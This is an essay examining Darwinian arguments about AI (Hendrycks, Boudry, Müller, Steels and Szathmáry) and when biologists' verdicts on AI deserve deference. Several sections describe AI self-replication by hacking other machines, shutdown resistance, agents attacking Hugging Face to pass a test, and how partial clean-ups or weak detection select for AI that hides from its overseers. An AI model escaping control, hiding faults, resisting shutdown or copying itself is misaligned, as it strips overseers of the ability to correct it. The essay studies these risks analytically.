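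The changed agents are a majority after 142 rounds and make up 99% of the population after 236. If each round is one generation, 142 rounds would take about 3,500 years for people, who have about 25 years to a generation, but less than five months for agents that reproduce daily.

If any condition fails, the change stops. Without variation, there is nothing to select. If both kinds leave equally many copies, only luck can alter their shares. If each new agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting the changed line, whatever its parent had, the share of agents with that line returns to one in 1,000 every round. The formula does not include the reason the changed agents leave more copies. Customers might prefer them, or they might be better at copying themselves onto other people's computers.

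Population geneticists also study the effects of chance, and Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found that their mathematics applies to AI. A simple learner that trains on its predecessor's output exactly follows the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of how variants spread or vanish by chance in a finite population. If a word makes up 1% of a model's output and its successor trains on a sample of 100 words, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the sample will not contain the word, and later generations cannot recover it from the successor. Adding real data brings lost variants back, as immigrants do in a biological population. The effect depends on the number of real samples rather than their share of the total.

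Gilestro also found a counterpart to an old objection to Darwin. If offspring were a blend of their parents, as many people believed in Darwin's time, a useful new trait would fade within a few generations. Training a model on the average of several parents' outputs likewise cancels the benefit of having several parents. Merging models so that each contributes what it does best avoids this, and merged language models outperformed all their parents. Because Gilestro tested the parallels in trained networks, they are good evidence that this part of biology applies to AI, though they can't be used to predict which traits selection will favour.

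### More and less Darwinian populations

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that populations can be more or less Darwinian. Most computer viruses, for example, reproduce without varying, and human empires grow at different rates without clearly having offspring. Boudry and Friederich use his framework to ask how Darwinian AI development is.

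| Measure | Clearest Darwinian cases | AI systems today |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | Very high, with occasional errors | Practically exact; changes come from training and design |
| Reproductive specialisation | Separate cells for reproduction | None; anyone who holds the file can copy it |
| Effect of small changes on success | Mostly gradual | Gradual for fine-tuning, but new designs can make large leaps |
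| Reasons for success | The individual's own features | Its features, but also its maker's prices and marketing |
| Source of inherited traits | One or two parents | Many sources, including rivals' published work |
| Direction | None | People choose many of the changes and most of the winners |

Boudry and Friederich think the most important measure is how much someone directs the selection. Lewontin's conditions do not include this, so wild wolves and poodles whose owners choose every mate both meet them.

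### Hendrycks: competition favours selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens safety measures.

Hendrycks argues that selfish agents could spread even if nobody wants them. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some illegal ones, so it will generally earn more. Rivals then copy it or lose business. Even if some developers build unselfish agents, Hendrycks expects less scrupulous agents to outcompete them. He adds that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than on years, and that AI generations could eventually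 take minutes.

But an agent's earnings also depend on how others respond. If customers avoid an agent that might break the law on their behalf, or a court holds its owner liable, the extra options can cost more than they bring in. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on how well customers, courts and regulators can detect and punish such behaviour.

The word "selfish" also has an unusually broad meaning in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates it, applies the word to any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense. By this definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems is selfish, even if it has no wish to survive. Such traits could do serious harm, but they are not evidence of an instinct like an animal's.

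### Boudry and Friederich: AI is domesticated

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks changes what he means by natural selection partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that selection acts on AI, but he bases his claim that selection produces selfishness on cases where nobody controls it. Dogs also evolved under Lewontin's conditions, and many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

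Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if the animals have escaped that control. By this standard AI is domesticated, since people decide which models to build, keep and release. It could still be dangerous, because an army could breed lethal AI just as people bred some dogs to fight.

Competition between companies doesn't necessarily make products more dangerous either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses, and so more ways to fail, and because its makers don't fully understand how it works. But they note that farmers bred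 plants for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Some of those farmers' potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, so breeding without that understanding can produce unwanted results.

A selfish AI that understood how people were selecting it could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. Their answer is good against an argument from selection alone, but instrumental convergence could give an AI a reason to deceive even without earlier selection for deception.

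They do accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that reproduce without human supervision and compete with one another over many generations. Such systems could well become aggressive and resist being switched off.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Its abstract distinguishes two scenarios. In the *breeder scenario*, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Boudry considers these equivalent to his own categories of domesticated and feral AI.

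Their main example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Tom Ray created more than 30 years ago. In it, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first self-copying program by hand but set no goal for its descendants. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, some programs evolved into parasites that left out the resource-intensive copying steps and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts became resistant, and other programs then exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, followed by cheats that took advantage of them.

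A parasite can arise simply in such a world. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* describes a similar simulation, in which a replicator that lost part of its program could no longer copy itself but still resembled the others closely enough to get past their defences. Selection thus produced a kind of deception in programs that had no intentions.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current AI research is moving closer to an ecosystem, and they point to the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that started with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high test scores and few offspring. The parent analysed records of its own test performance, proposed a new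 feature and wrote it into its own code. The resulting agent entered the archive only if it worked and could still edit code. The score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20% to 50% with the same underlying language model throughout.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry compares the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics, and credits the comparison to the chatbot Claude. He is right that people chose the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests and so decided which agents reproduced. Zhang and colleagues also set rules for choosing parents that the agents could not alter, and ran everything in isolation. Yet the rule for admitting new agents did favour one trait that matters in an ecosystem, the ability to keep producing modified descendants.

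Some later systems also let agents edit the procedure that modifies them, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure is close to what biologists mean by fitness. These remain breeder scenarios as long as people set the test and the agents cannot change it.

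The two scenarios can also mix. *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Richards, 2026) describes an experiment that began with random 32-byte programs and no instructions for copying. Programs that correctly evaluated a polynomial got more chances to interact with others. Self-copying and problem-solving evolved together, and the pressure to solve problems made compact, robust copying appear sooner. So by selecting for a useful skill, people can speed up the evolution of self-copying that nobody designed. However, these programs were far simpler than any language model and ran in a simulation that let them modify one another.

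### Selecting for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that domestication is a poor guide to AI. People bred animals and plants for traits that did not affect control. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no better at escaping from the farm. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it to deceive people and escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports their further point that an organism can do harm without being intelligent, as the rabies virus does when it manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

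Boudry again answers with chess programs, which have improved for decades without becoming harder to control, but this example is as limited here as it was for shutdown. He also cites better evidence from an analysis by Will Rinehart. Rinehart found that newer language models score higher on tests of alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people want) and that competition has encouraged companies to develop better alignment methods.

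Selecting for intelligence reduces control only if the more capable variants are usually harder to control. In that case, developers lose a little control with each choice unless they also select for controllability. The trend in alignment scores suggests that developers have so far improved both capability and controllability. But the scores are reliable only if a model cannot work out how to pass the tests while remaining hard to control, and a more capable model may be better at that.

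### Why imperfect containment favours escape

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect self-replicating AI to evolve ways around attempts to control it, as bacteria have with antibiotics, because any control that is not completely effective will select most strongly for the ability to evade it. When penicillin became available in the 1940s, it easily cured most *Staphylococcus aureus* infections. The National Academies describe how antibiotics have since driven bacteria to evolve defences against all but the newest drugs.

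Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading, and ten of them have a change that helps them hide. A clean-up deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. About 1,000 ordinary copies and five hidden ones remain, so the hidden share has risen from 0.001% to 0.5%. If the survivors multiply back to a million and defenders repeat the clean-up, the hidden share reaches about 70%. Each clean-up removes nearly all the copies, but the same method can no longer control the population left after the second.

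The argument holds only if all three of Lewontin's conditions are met. If every copy of a program is identical, none hides better than the others, so deleting some copies makes the program rarer without making it harder to delete. Deleting every copy also prevents selection, because none survive to reproduce. This is why the three researchers want human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

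*How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* reports that many farmers use chemicals to contain pests rather than eradicate them. This can also slow resistance, because ordinary pests survive and compete with resistant ones. But in the paper's analysis of medical treatment, containment sometimes fails sooner than aggressive treatment, so neither policy is always better. Preventing uncontrolled replication from starting avoids having to choose between them.

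Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eliminate, and expects it to appear one day by accident or malice. He doubts that it would end the world, because defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison with parasites is reasonable as long as AI depends on power stations and data centres that people maintain. It would be much weaker for AI that could maintain itself, because a competitor for the same resources can survive without its rival. The three researchers give the example of cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life.

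### The exchange in PNAS

In a PNAS commentary, Boudry argued that *Evolvable AI* overstates how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Anyone can copy and modify freely downloadable models, and users may select them for attracting attention or evading filters even if the original developer selected for docility. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the longer version of Boudry's argument, replies that these users are like medieval farmers, who were also many separate breeders, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one selfish type.

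Darwin's "unconscious selection" falls between natural selection and deliberate breeding. People keep the animals they like best and change the breed without planning to. A company that keeps whichever chatbot holds users' attention longest may likewise select for manipulation without wanting it. Boudry attributes such harm to human motives, as with cigarettes designed to be addictive. He is right about the cause, but people who select only for a result may not notice which trait produces it.

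In *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defend their warning on several grounds. One is the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious harm. Another is that developers can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, but a million uses would include about 100 failures.

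In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that followed when countries avoided nuclear power. He concedes that breeding by behaviour alone is risky, but points out that people bred animals that way until recently. He also denies that today's language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth leaves more offspring if its misleading wing patterns work, whereas a deployed model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

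That last claim conflicts with his own earlier argument. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he wrote that companies retrain models that deceive, which means that deception does affect what later models inherit. Its effect then depends on how often developers notice. Suppose that hiding a fault raises a variant's chance of selection by b if nobody notices and lowers it by c if somebody does. If developers notice a share d of cases, selection favours hiding when

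(1 − d)b > dc, or **d < b/(b + c)**.

If a variant loses nine times as much when its hiding is discovered as it gains when hiding succeeds, developers have to catch more than a tenth of cases to select against hiding. Neither side estimates d, the fraction of cases developers catch.

### Could people and AI evolve as one individual?

*Evolvable AI* also suggests that AI could bring about a new major transition in evolution. In such transitions, things that once reproduced separately come to reproduce together, as when microbes merged to form the first complex cells. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) considers whether people and AI could combine in this way.

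Selection can act on pairs of partners only if some pairs survive and reproduce better than others and pass on what made the difference. Rainey's central condition is therefore that children inherit the interactions between people and AI devices that affect survival and reproduction. Human genetics already makes children resemble their parents. To pass on the AI part, parents would only have to copy the algorithms on their devices to the devices they give their children. Rainey argues that social customs could impose this inheritance from outside, without biology having to supply it.

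Copying the files would be easy, but the rest of the condition is harder to meet. If millions of families use the same chatbot, there is little variation between families to select. If a child's device runs a newer model from another company, whatever the parents' AI had learned may be lost. Even if families passed on distinct AI systems, selection would act on the pairs only if those systems affected how many surviving children the families had. This selection would also take human generations, making it much slower than the kind Hendrycks fears.

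### The facts that divide them

All sides accept that AI that copies itself, varies and competes outside human control would be dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The sides disagree about how close current AI is to doing this, and biology cannot settle that question.

Whether AI can copy itself without help is disputed. *Evolvable AI* stated that no known agent could fully replicate itself, according to The Brighter Side of News, but by July its authors were citing new experiments. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into vulnerable computers and set up a working copy of a model there, including its weights and the software that runs it as an agent. A Qwen model small enough for a single AI chip succeeded in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6%, and the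 later Opus 4.6 in 81%, though it was copying Qwen's weights rather than its own. A successful copy could then attack another computer.

A lineage grows only if each copy leaves more than one successor, on average, before someone shuts it down. At a success rate of 33%, each copy would need to attack at least four computers as vulnerable as those in the test, and at 6% it would need to attack at least 17. The experiment does not show how many such computers exist outside the laboratory, how many of those have suitable chips, or how quickly their owners would notice.

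An AI agent can escape human control and copy itself without evolving by natural selection. If every copy has the same weights, software and prompt, there is no variation to select. The agent could create variation by rewriting its prompt or fine-tuning its weights, but selection would also require that its descendants inherit the changes and that the changes affect how many copies survive.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking each AI system for five properties:

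- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or weights persist in later versions.
- Something changes them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Some variants do better than others, whether by test scores, sales or evading control.
- It has access to an environment such as the web or rented computers.

A system could have all five and still be under a breeder's control. The Darwin Gödel Machine is nearly an example. A regulator would therefore also need to know who can stop the copying and who sets the standard for success. Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each system's lineage, including changes to its prompts, memories and weights. If those records also showed who started each copy and why each variant was kept or deleted, investigators could tell whether a trait was spreading because people chose it or because it helped the system to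 copy itself.

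## When is a biologist an expert on AI, and when a trespasser?

Population geneticists can calculate what selection would do to AI that copied itself outside human control. They can't use their methods to work out how close AI is to doing so, but biologists have published confident answers to that question too. A reader who can't check either claim has to decide how far a biologist's authority extends.

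### Experts outside their field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against atomic weapons. He later told the public that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested this and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless science. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes Pauling as an *epistemic trespasser*, an expert in one field who passes judgement in another where he lacks competence.

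The philosopher Ballantyne defines a field by its questions rather than by university departments, so a field can be very narrow. Experts in a field have enough evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. They can still be wrong. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, but many of his views were mistaken.

A trespasser may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. A neuroscientist who trains artificial networks every day has many of the skills needed to judge language models, but may not have read the experiments on how these models behave as agents. A zoologist may have read them all without realising how much the results depend on the wording of the instructions. Clearer instructions ended Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown, but someone who did not expect this could mistake the resistance for a fixed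 trait of the model.

Ballantyne has no objection to experts investigating questions outside their field. He objects to confident opinions about them.

### Questions that need several fields

A *hybrid question* is one that nobody can answer well without evidence or skills from more than one field. Ballantyne's example is the question of what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A question can also become hybrid over time. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers studied free will mainly with thought experiments. Neuroscientists and psychologists then reported unconscious brain activity before apparently free choices, which made evidence from their fields relevant. The philosopher Alfred Mele learned enough of the science to assess it, but Ballantyne thinks most people on either side have not made the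 same effort.

Most forecasts about AI draw on several fields. Predicting whether AI agents will resist being switched off a decade from now requires knowing what training does to a network, what causes such resistance in animals, and what companies will choose to build. An AI researcher who expects machines to take over because intelligent species dominate less intelligent ones is making a claim about animals, and is trespassing as much as a biologist who declares what gradient descent can never produce.

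Experts who realise that they have trespassed can learn the other field or go back to a narrower question. Going back can be hard, because the narrower question may also depend on other fields. A philosopher might stop asking whether people are free and ask only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, but the laws of nature and experiments on people's intuitions are relevant to that question too. A biologist can go back more easily, because biologists can explain why animals avoid death without knowing anything about AI.

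### Do a biologist's skills transfer?

Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer, two of which are relevant here. The first is that the other field has no relevant evidence or skills. He accepts this defence when the other field is astrology, but warns that outsiders are often too quick to dismiss research they don't understand. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the question. Joseph LeConte, for example, believed that his evidence about animals had settled whether a flying machine was possible. A trespasser who claims this has to explain why informed people are still arguing about the question.

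Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that skills learned in one field also work in another. In a 1941 experiment, boys shot at an underwater target with an air gun. When the target's depth changed, the boys who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it. But even small changes of setting can prevent such transfer. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling food in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. People may also apply a skill where it doesn't belong. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number.

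Skills are more likely to transfer between two fields if the fields' problems share a deep structure and the expert knows that they do. Population geneticists have good reason to believe that their field shares such a structure with one part of AI, because Gilestro showed that the mathematics they use for chance losses also applies to models trained on earlier models' output. Skill at reading animals' motives is much less likely to transfer. A zoologist may infer fear from an animal's posture and flight, but a language model can write as if it were afraid because frightened people wrote some of its training text.

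### Authority that outsiders can't check

According to Ballantyne, experts who recognise that they lack another field's evidence or skills have a reason to be less confident, unless one of the defences applies. Trespassers seldom recognise what they lack, because people who know little about a subject often can't tell that they judge it poorly. Ballantyne acknowledges that many will remain confident.

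In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, DiPaolo (2021) argues that an account of the wrong must cover trespassers who don't acknowledge what they are doing, and must explain why it matters that they are experts. He thinks they abuse their authority and neglect the vulnerability of novices, who depend on experts because they can't check what experts tell them. By this standard, a neuroscientist does little wrong by telling friends at dinner that AI will never want power, but does something worse by publishing the claim as a result of neuroscience, because readers will trust it due to training that doesn't cover it.

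A disclaimer may not be enough to keep a biologist from trespassing. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022), a study of experts in court, argues that witnesses who merely add that they are not speaking as experts still trespass. It also argues that judges and jurors can often recognise a trespasser from credentials and track record. Magazine readers can look up a biologist's credentials too, but they can't cross-examine the biologist.

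Ballantyne and DiPaolo identify different faults, and a verdict on AI can have only one of them. A biologist who openly guesses about AI may be unreliable without abusing any authority. One who happens to be right about AI, but presents the conclusion as settled biology, still misleads people about how much they can trust it.

### Fields are not property

Experts can sometimes comment on another field without trespassing, because fields overlap. A pharmacist who warns a doctor that two drugs are dangerous together is using knowledge that both professions share. Neuroscience and AI share the mathematics of learning from reward, among other things. A researcher who studies dopamine can therefore speak with some authority about how an artificial system learns from prediction errors, but has no special knowledge of which systems companies will want to sell.

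Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think an outsider's opinion is justified only if the outsider also knows how and to whom to defer, which means taking specialists' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously. A biologist could meet this condition and still disagree with AI researchers, but would have to know what those researchers disagree about among themselves.

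In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith questions whether anyone has the right to keep outsiders out of a field. He points out that communities of experts usually decide for themselves who belongs, so a group can control a field without having the expertise it claims. His example is string theorists, who he says repeatedly promised tests of their theory that never came. Smith also objects to Ballantyne's description of Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on religion. Dawkins had by then spent at least a decade writing mainly about religion, and Smith sees no reason why philosophers should decide whether that makes him a scholar of it.

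Smith adds that outsiders can be useful. He cites a study in which hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make safety gear more comfortable, so that people would wear it. Each group was significantly better at finding novel solutions for the other groups than for its own. But people can try a new knee pad and discard it if it fails, which they can't do with a forecast about AI in 2040. Smith's example of the journalist Zeynep Tufekci is stronger evidence, because it involved a disputed fact. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, she argued against official advice on masks, and the health authorities later accepted that she had been right.

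His objection is strongest where nobody can demonstrate expertise. Chemists can prove theirs by making useful things happen and telling others how to repeat them. AI developers can likewise prove that they know how to build a model by producing one that works, but this doesn't prove that they know what AI will be like in twenty years. Biologists who comment on that question are therefore not intruding on anyone's proven expertise. They still need evidence for their claims, and they can't get it by calling everyone else a trespasser.

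### Who is trespassing in the debate about AI?

In the July 2026 essay that followed his exchange with the evolvable-AI researchers, Boudry argued that technical knowledge of AI is not enough to judge what superintelligent systems would do. He thinks this also requires knowing what psychologists and biologists have learned about what it takes to have goals or interests, and he calls many AI experts naive about both fields. In his account, an evolved creature's goals are drives that hold in every situation and are tied to a sense of self and an impulse to survive, while a digital system's "goals" are narrow targets that depend on context. He suspects that using the same word for both leads people to expect machines to be selfish and aggressive.

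This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects an AI to hoard resources because ambitious people do. However, a forecast may need a different concept of a goal from biology's. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI's future, replied to a similar criticism by saying that people inside leading AI companies talk about models' motivations because doing so is useful and predictive. Researchers can test whether talking this way helps predict behaviour without deciding whether the motivations are like an animal's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had the sort of narrow target that Boudry describes, since they were trying to pass a test.

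Boudry denies that language models deceive in the biological sense, but accepts that the appearance of deception can be "worrying enough". A biologist can say with authority whether a model's behaviour meets biology's definition of deception, but people can lose money to a chatbot's false statement even if it doesn't meet that definition.

The biologist PZ Myers also complained, in *Biology don’t care* (September 2026) on his blog Pharyngula, that AI advocates in an online conversation were using concepts from evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". Myers is well qualified to recognise such misuse. If he is right, the advocates were trespassing, and any conclusion that depends on their error loses its support. But he would need other evidence to show that their conclusions about AI are false.

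Biologists also don't always agree about AI. In May, Pharyngula's *Oh god…Dawkins said what now?* (2026) ridiculed Dawkins for his reaction to Claude. Dawkins had given the chatbot a novel he was writing and was moved by how subtly it seemed to understand the book. Dawkins and his critic are both biologists, so a reader who simply trusted biologists would not know which of them to believe.

### Expertise needs feedback

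The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked in 2009 when people should trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, and Klein for studying fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to have learnable patterns, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. They thought long-range political forecasts fail the first condition, however experienced the forecaster is.

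Biologists and AI researchers both get useful feedback on part of their work. An engineer who changes a training procedure may learn within days whether the error falls. A neuroscientist who expects a group of cells to respond to a light can record from them to check. Neither has had much feedback on forecasts of AI ten or twenty years ahead. It took some years to become clear that Zador's 2019 verdict on networks' language and reasoning was wrong, and a forecaster who waits that long for each result will have only a few to learn from in a career.

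The patterns may also change before anyone has learned them. Experience with models that mostly imitate text may be a poor guide to models that learn mainly from reward. AI researchers probably have an advantage in predicting the next model, since they have seen how the last few turned out, but this advantage is likely to shrink for models further in the future.

Ballantyne similarly asks trespassers who claim that their skills have transferred to demonstrate them. He suggests that a classical pianist who claims to play jazz like Oscar Peterson without having studied it should sit down and play.

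Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, which an expert often can't explain. When a biologist gives an argument about AI, others can examine each step, even if nobody has a record of successful forecasts.

### How a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.33

Suppose a neuroscientist predicts that an AI system will always be poor at skills it first meets late in training. The argument has the three parts of any such verdict:

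- **F**, the finding: in young animals, early experience can settle connections so firmly that later experience cannot fully change them.
- **B**, the bridge premise: early training settles this system's weights in the same way.
- **A**, the claim about AI: the finished system will be poor at skills it met late.

The finding is well established, so let its probability be f = 0.95. Experiments on artificial networks have given mixed results, so let the probability of the bridge premise, if the finding is true, be b = 0.5. Even if both are true, the developers might enlarge the network or return to an earlier copy. Let the probability of the claim about AI, given both, be a = 0.7. The probability that all three are true, and the argument therefore sound, is

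f × b × a = 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ **0.33**.

The argument is probably unsound, even though the finding it starts from is almost certainly right. A reader who applies the neuroscientist's 0.95 to the whole argument will be nearly three times too confident in it. Even if more research on kittens made the finding certain, the argument's probability would rise only to 0.35, whereas certainty about the bridge premise would raise it to about 0.67.

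The system may be poor at late skills for some other reason, for instance because its developers stopped training too soon. Let r be the probability of the claim about AI if the finding or the bridge premise is false. Its total probability is then

P(A) = fba + (1 − fb)r.

With r = 0.4, the total is 0.33 + 0.525 × 0.4 ≈ 0.54. The conclusion is then slightly more likely to be true than false, although the argument for it is probably unsound. If r is 0.7, the same as a, the total is 0.7 whatever f and b are, so the biology doesn't affect the forecast. We can therefore learn about AI from the finding only if we have reason to think that the probability of the claim depends on whether the bridge premise holds.

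These calculations are easy to abuse. Someone who wants an argument to look weak can divide it into ten steps, give each a probability of 0.9, and multiply them to get 0.35. But each probability has to assume that the previous steps are true, so 0.9 is too low for the later steps if the early ones make them nearly certain.

### How far to defer

Deferring to experts on a claim means adopting their probability for it instead of one's own. The formula for P(A) contains four probabilities, and biologists can judge some of them better than others.

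Biologists are the best judges of f, the probability that the finding is true. When specialists in the relevant branch of biology agree, outsiders should generally accept their judgment. When specialists disagree, as they do about whether birds and mammals evolved their sensory circuits separately, outsiders should assign a lower f, even if one biologist is confident.

Biologists can also make conditional forecasts, such as "if the AI system has property p, then q will follow". Ballantyne treats such claims as part of the expert's own field, since someone else has to establish p. This works only if getting from p to q requires no knowledge of AI. For example, an evolutionary biologist deserves deference on the claim that if programs copy themselves with heritable differences, and some are better at evading deletion, then deletion that misses some programs will favour the better evaders, because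 this reasoning applies to anything with those properties. "If AI did not evolve, it will not resist being switched off" is also a conditional claim, but its truth depends on what else in training could produce resistance, and a biologist has no special authority on that. The neuroscientist's argument about late skills also depends mostly on what developers can do, so that conditional forecast belongs largely to AI researchers too.

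A reader who defers to the biologist on the whole verdict also has to trust the biologist on b and r. This is reasonable if someone has tested the bridge premise in the kind of AI system the verdict concerns, and if the biologist either has the skills of both fields or has worked closely with people who have the missing skills. Ballantyne compares such collaboration to an easement, a legal right to cross another person's land. But a collaborator may hold a view that most colleagues reject, and collaboration doesn't create feedback where there has been none. A reader can therefore accept parts of an argument about the distant future but has little reason to adopt anyone's overall confidence in the verdict.

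A reader can still combine the parts, taking f from biologists, and a and r from people who build and test AI systems. If people who know both fields put b anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability that the neuroscientist's argument is sound is between 0.13 and 0.53. With r = 0.4, the probability of the conclusion ranges only from about 0.46 to 0.63, so the experts' disagreement about the bridge premise affects the forecast less than it first appears to.

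*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that novices need expertise to reliably apply criteria for choosing between experts, such as which one has fewer financial interests, so they come close to trespassing themselves. For example, a reader might distrust an AI researcher who owns shares in an AI company and trust a biologist who is selling a book on AI, without being able to tell which interest distorts judgement more.

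Partial deference is easier for novices because they have to judge which evidence a claim depends on, rather than which expert is more honest. They can still get this wrong. For example, they may not notice that a sentence about "learning" has moved from kittens to neural networks. But they can ask whether anyone has tested the claim in an AI system, and if the biologist cites only animal studies, they have no reason to raise b on the biologist's word.

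## How do biologists' published verdicts on AI fare under these conditions?

Some verdicts biologists have published on AI are now old enough to check. In 2015 the website Edge asked contributors what they thought about machines that think. John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, replied that no single method could ever produce general intelligence.

### One method or many

Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, argued that natural selection assembled the human mind from many specialised programs, such as one that handles spatial relations and another that reads emotional expressions. Each is clever about its own subject and stupid about others, a trade-off he called the iron law of intelligence. The programs can also conflict, as they did when Tooby was halfway up a cliff and his terror of falling worked against his need to reach safety.

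He concluded that there could be "no master algorithm for general intelligence", and that intelligence would not simply appear once computers had enough transistors. He thought engineers would have to build many "idiot savants" and make them work together. His bridge premise is that computers face the same trade-off as brains. Both are tiny compared with the universe, so any program small enough to run on either has to ignore nearly everything.

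In one sense the iron law is a theorem. Suppose a learner sees the first three digits of a four-digit string of 0s and 1s, such as 0101, and has to guess the fourth. Every beginning has two possible endings, so any rule for guessing gets exactly 8 of the 16 possible strings right. For example, a rule that continues the pattern is right about 0101 but wrong about 0100. Mathematicians have similarly proved that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, a result called the "no free lunch" theorem.

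The problems people care about have a lot of structure in common. A method that exploits this structure can do well on most of them, even if it fails on problems nobody needs to solve. Tooby recognised that brains never had to solve every conceivable problem, but he thought AI laboratories were attempting the impossible task of building a machine that could. He did not consider that one method might be enough for the problems people care about.

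In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly 1 apart? Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, with about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, the exponent falls back towards 1, and he conjectured that this would happen with any arrangement. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, that have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose one, not a system trained specifically for mathematics.

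So Tooby was wrong about what a single training method could achieve. The network may still contain many specialised programs that nobody designed, since a proof does not reveal how the network that wrote it is organised. But gradient descent would have built those programs, which is the job of the master algorithm that Tooby ruled out. He was right that transistors would not be enough, because developers also needed the transformer and a huge amount of text. The text may explain why they could skip mapping the programs of the human mind, which he thought would be so useful. People had already written down much of what those programs produce, and a model could learn it by imitation.

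Another of his forecasts has held up better. He expected engineered intelligences to notice relationships that people had missed, because evolution has tried only a tiny share of all possible programs. The OpenAI proof uses algebraic number theory to solve an elementary problem in geometry, which greatly surprised number theorists.

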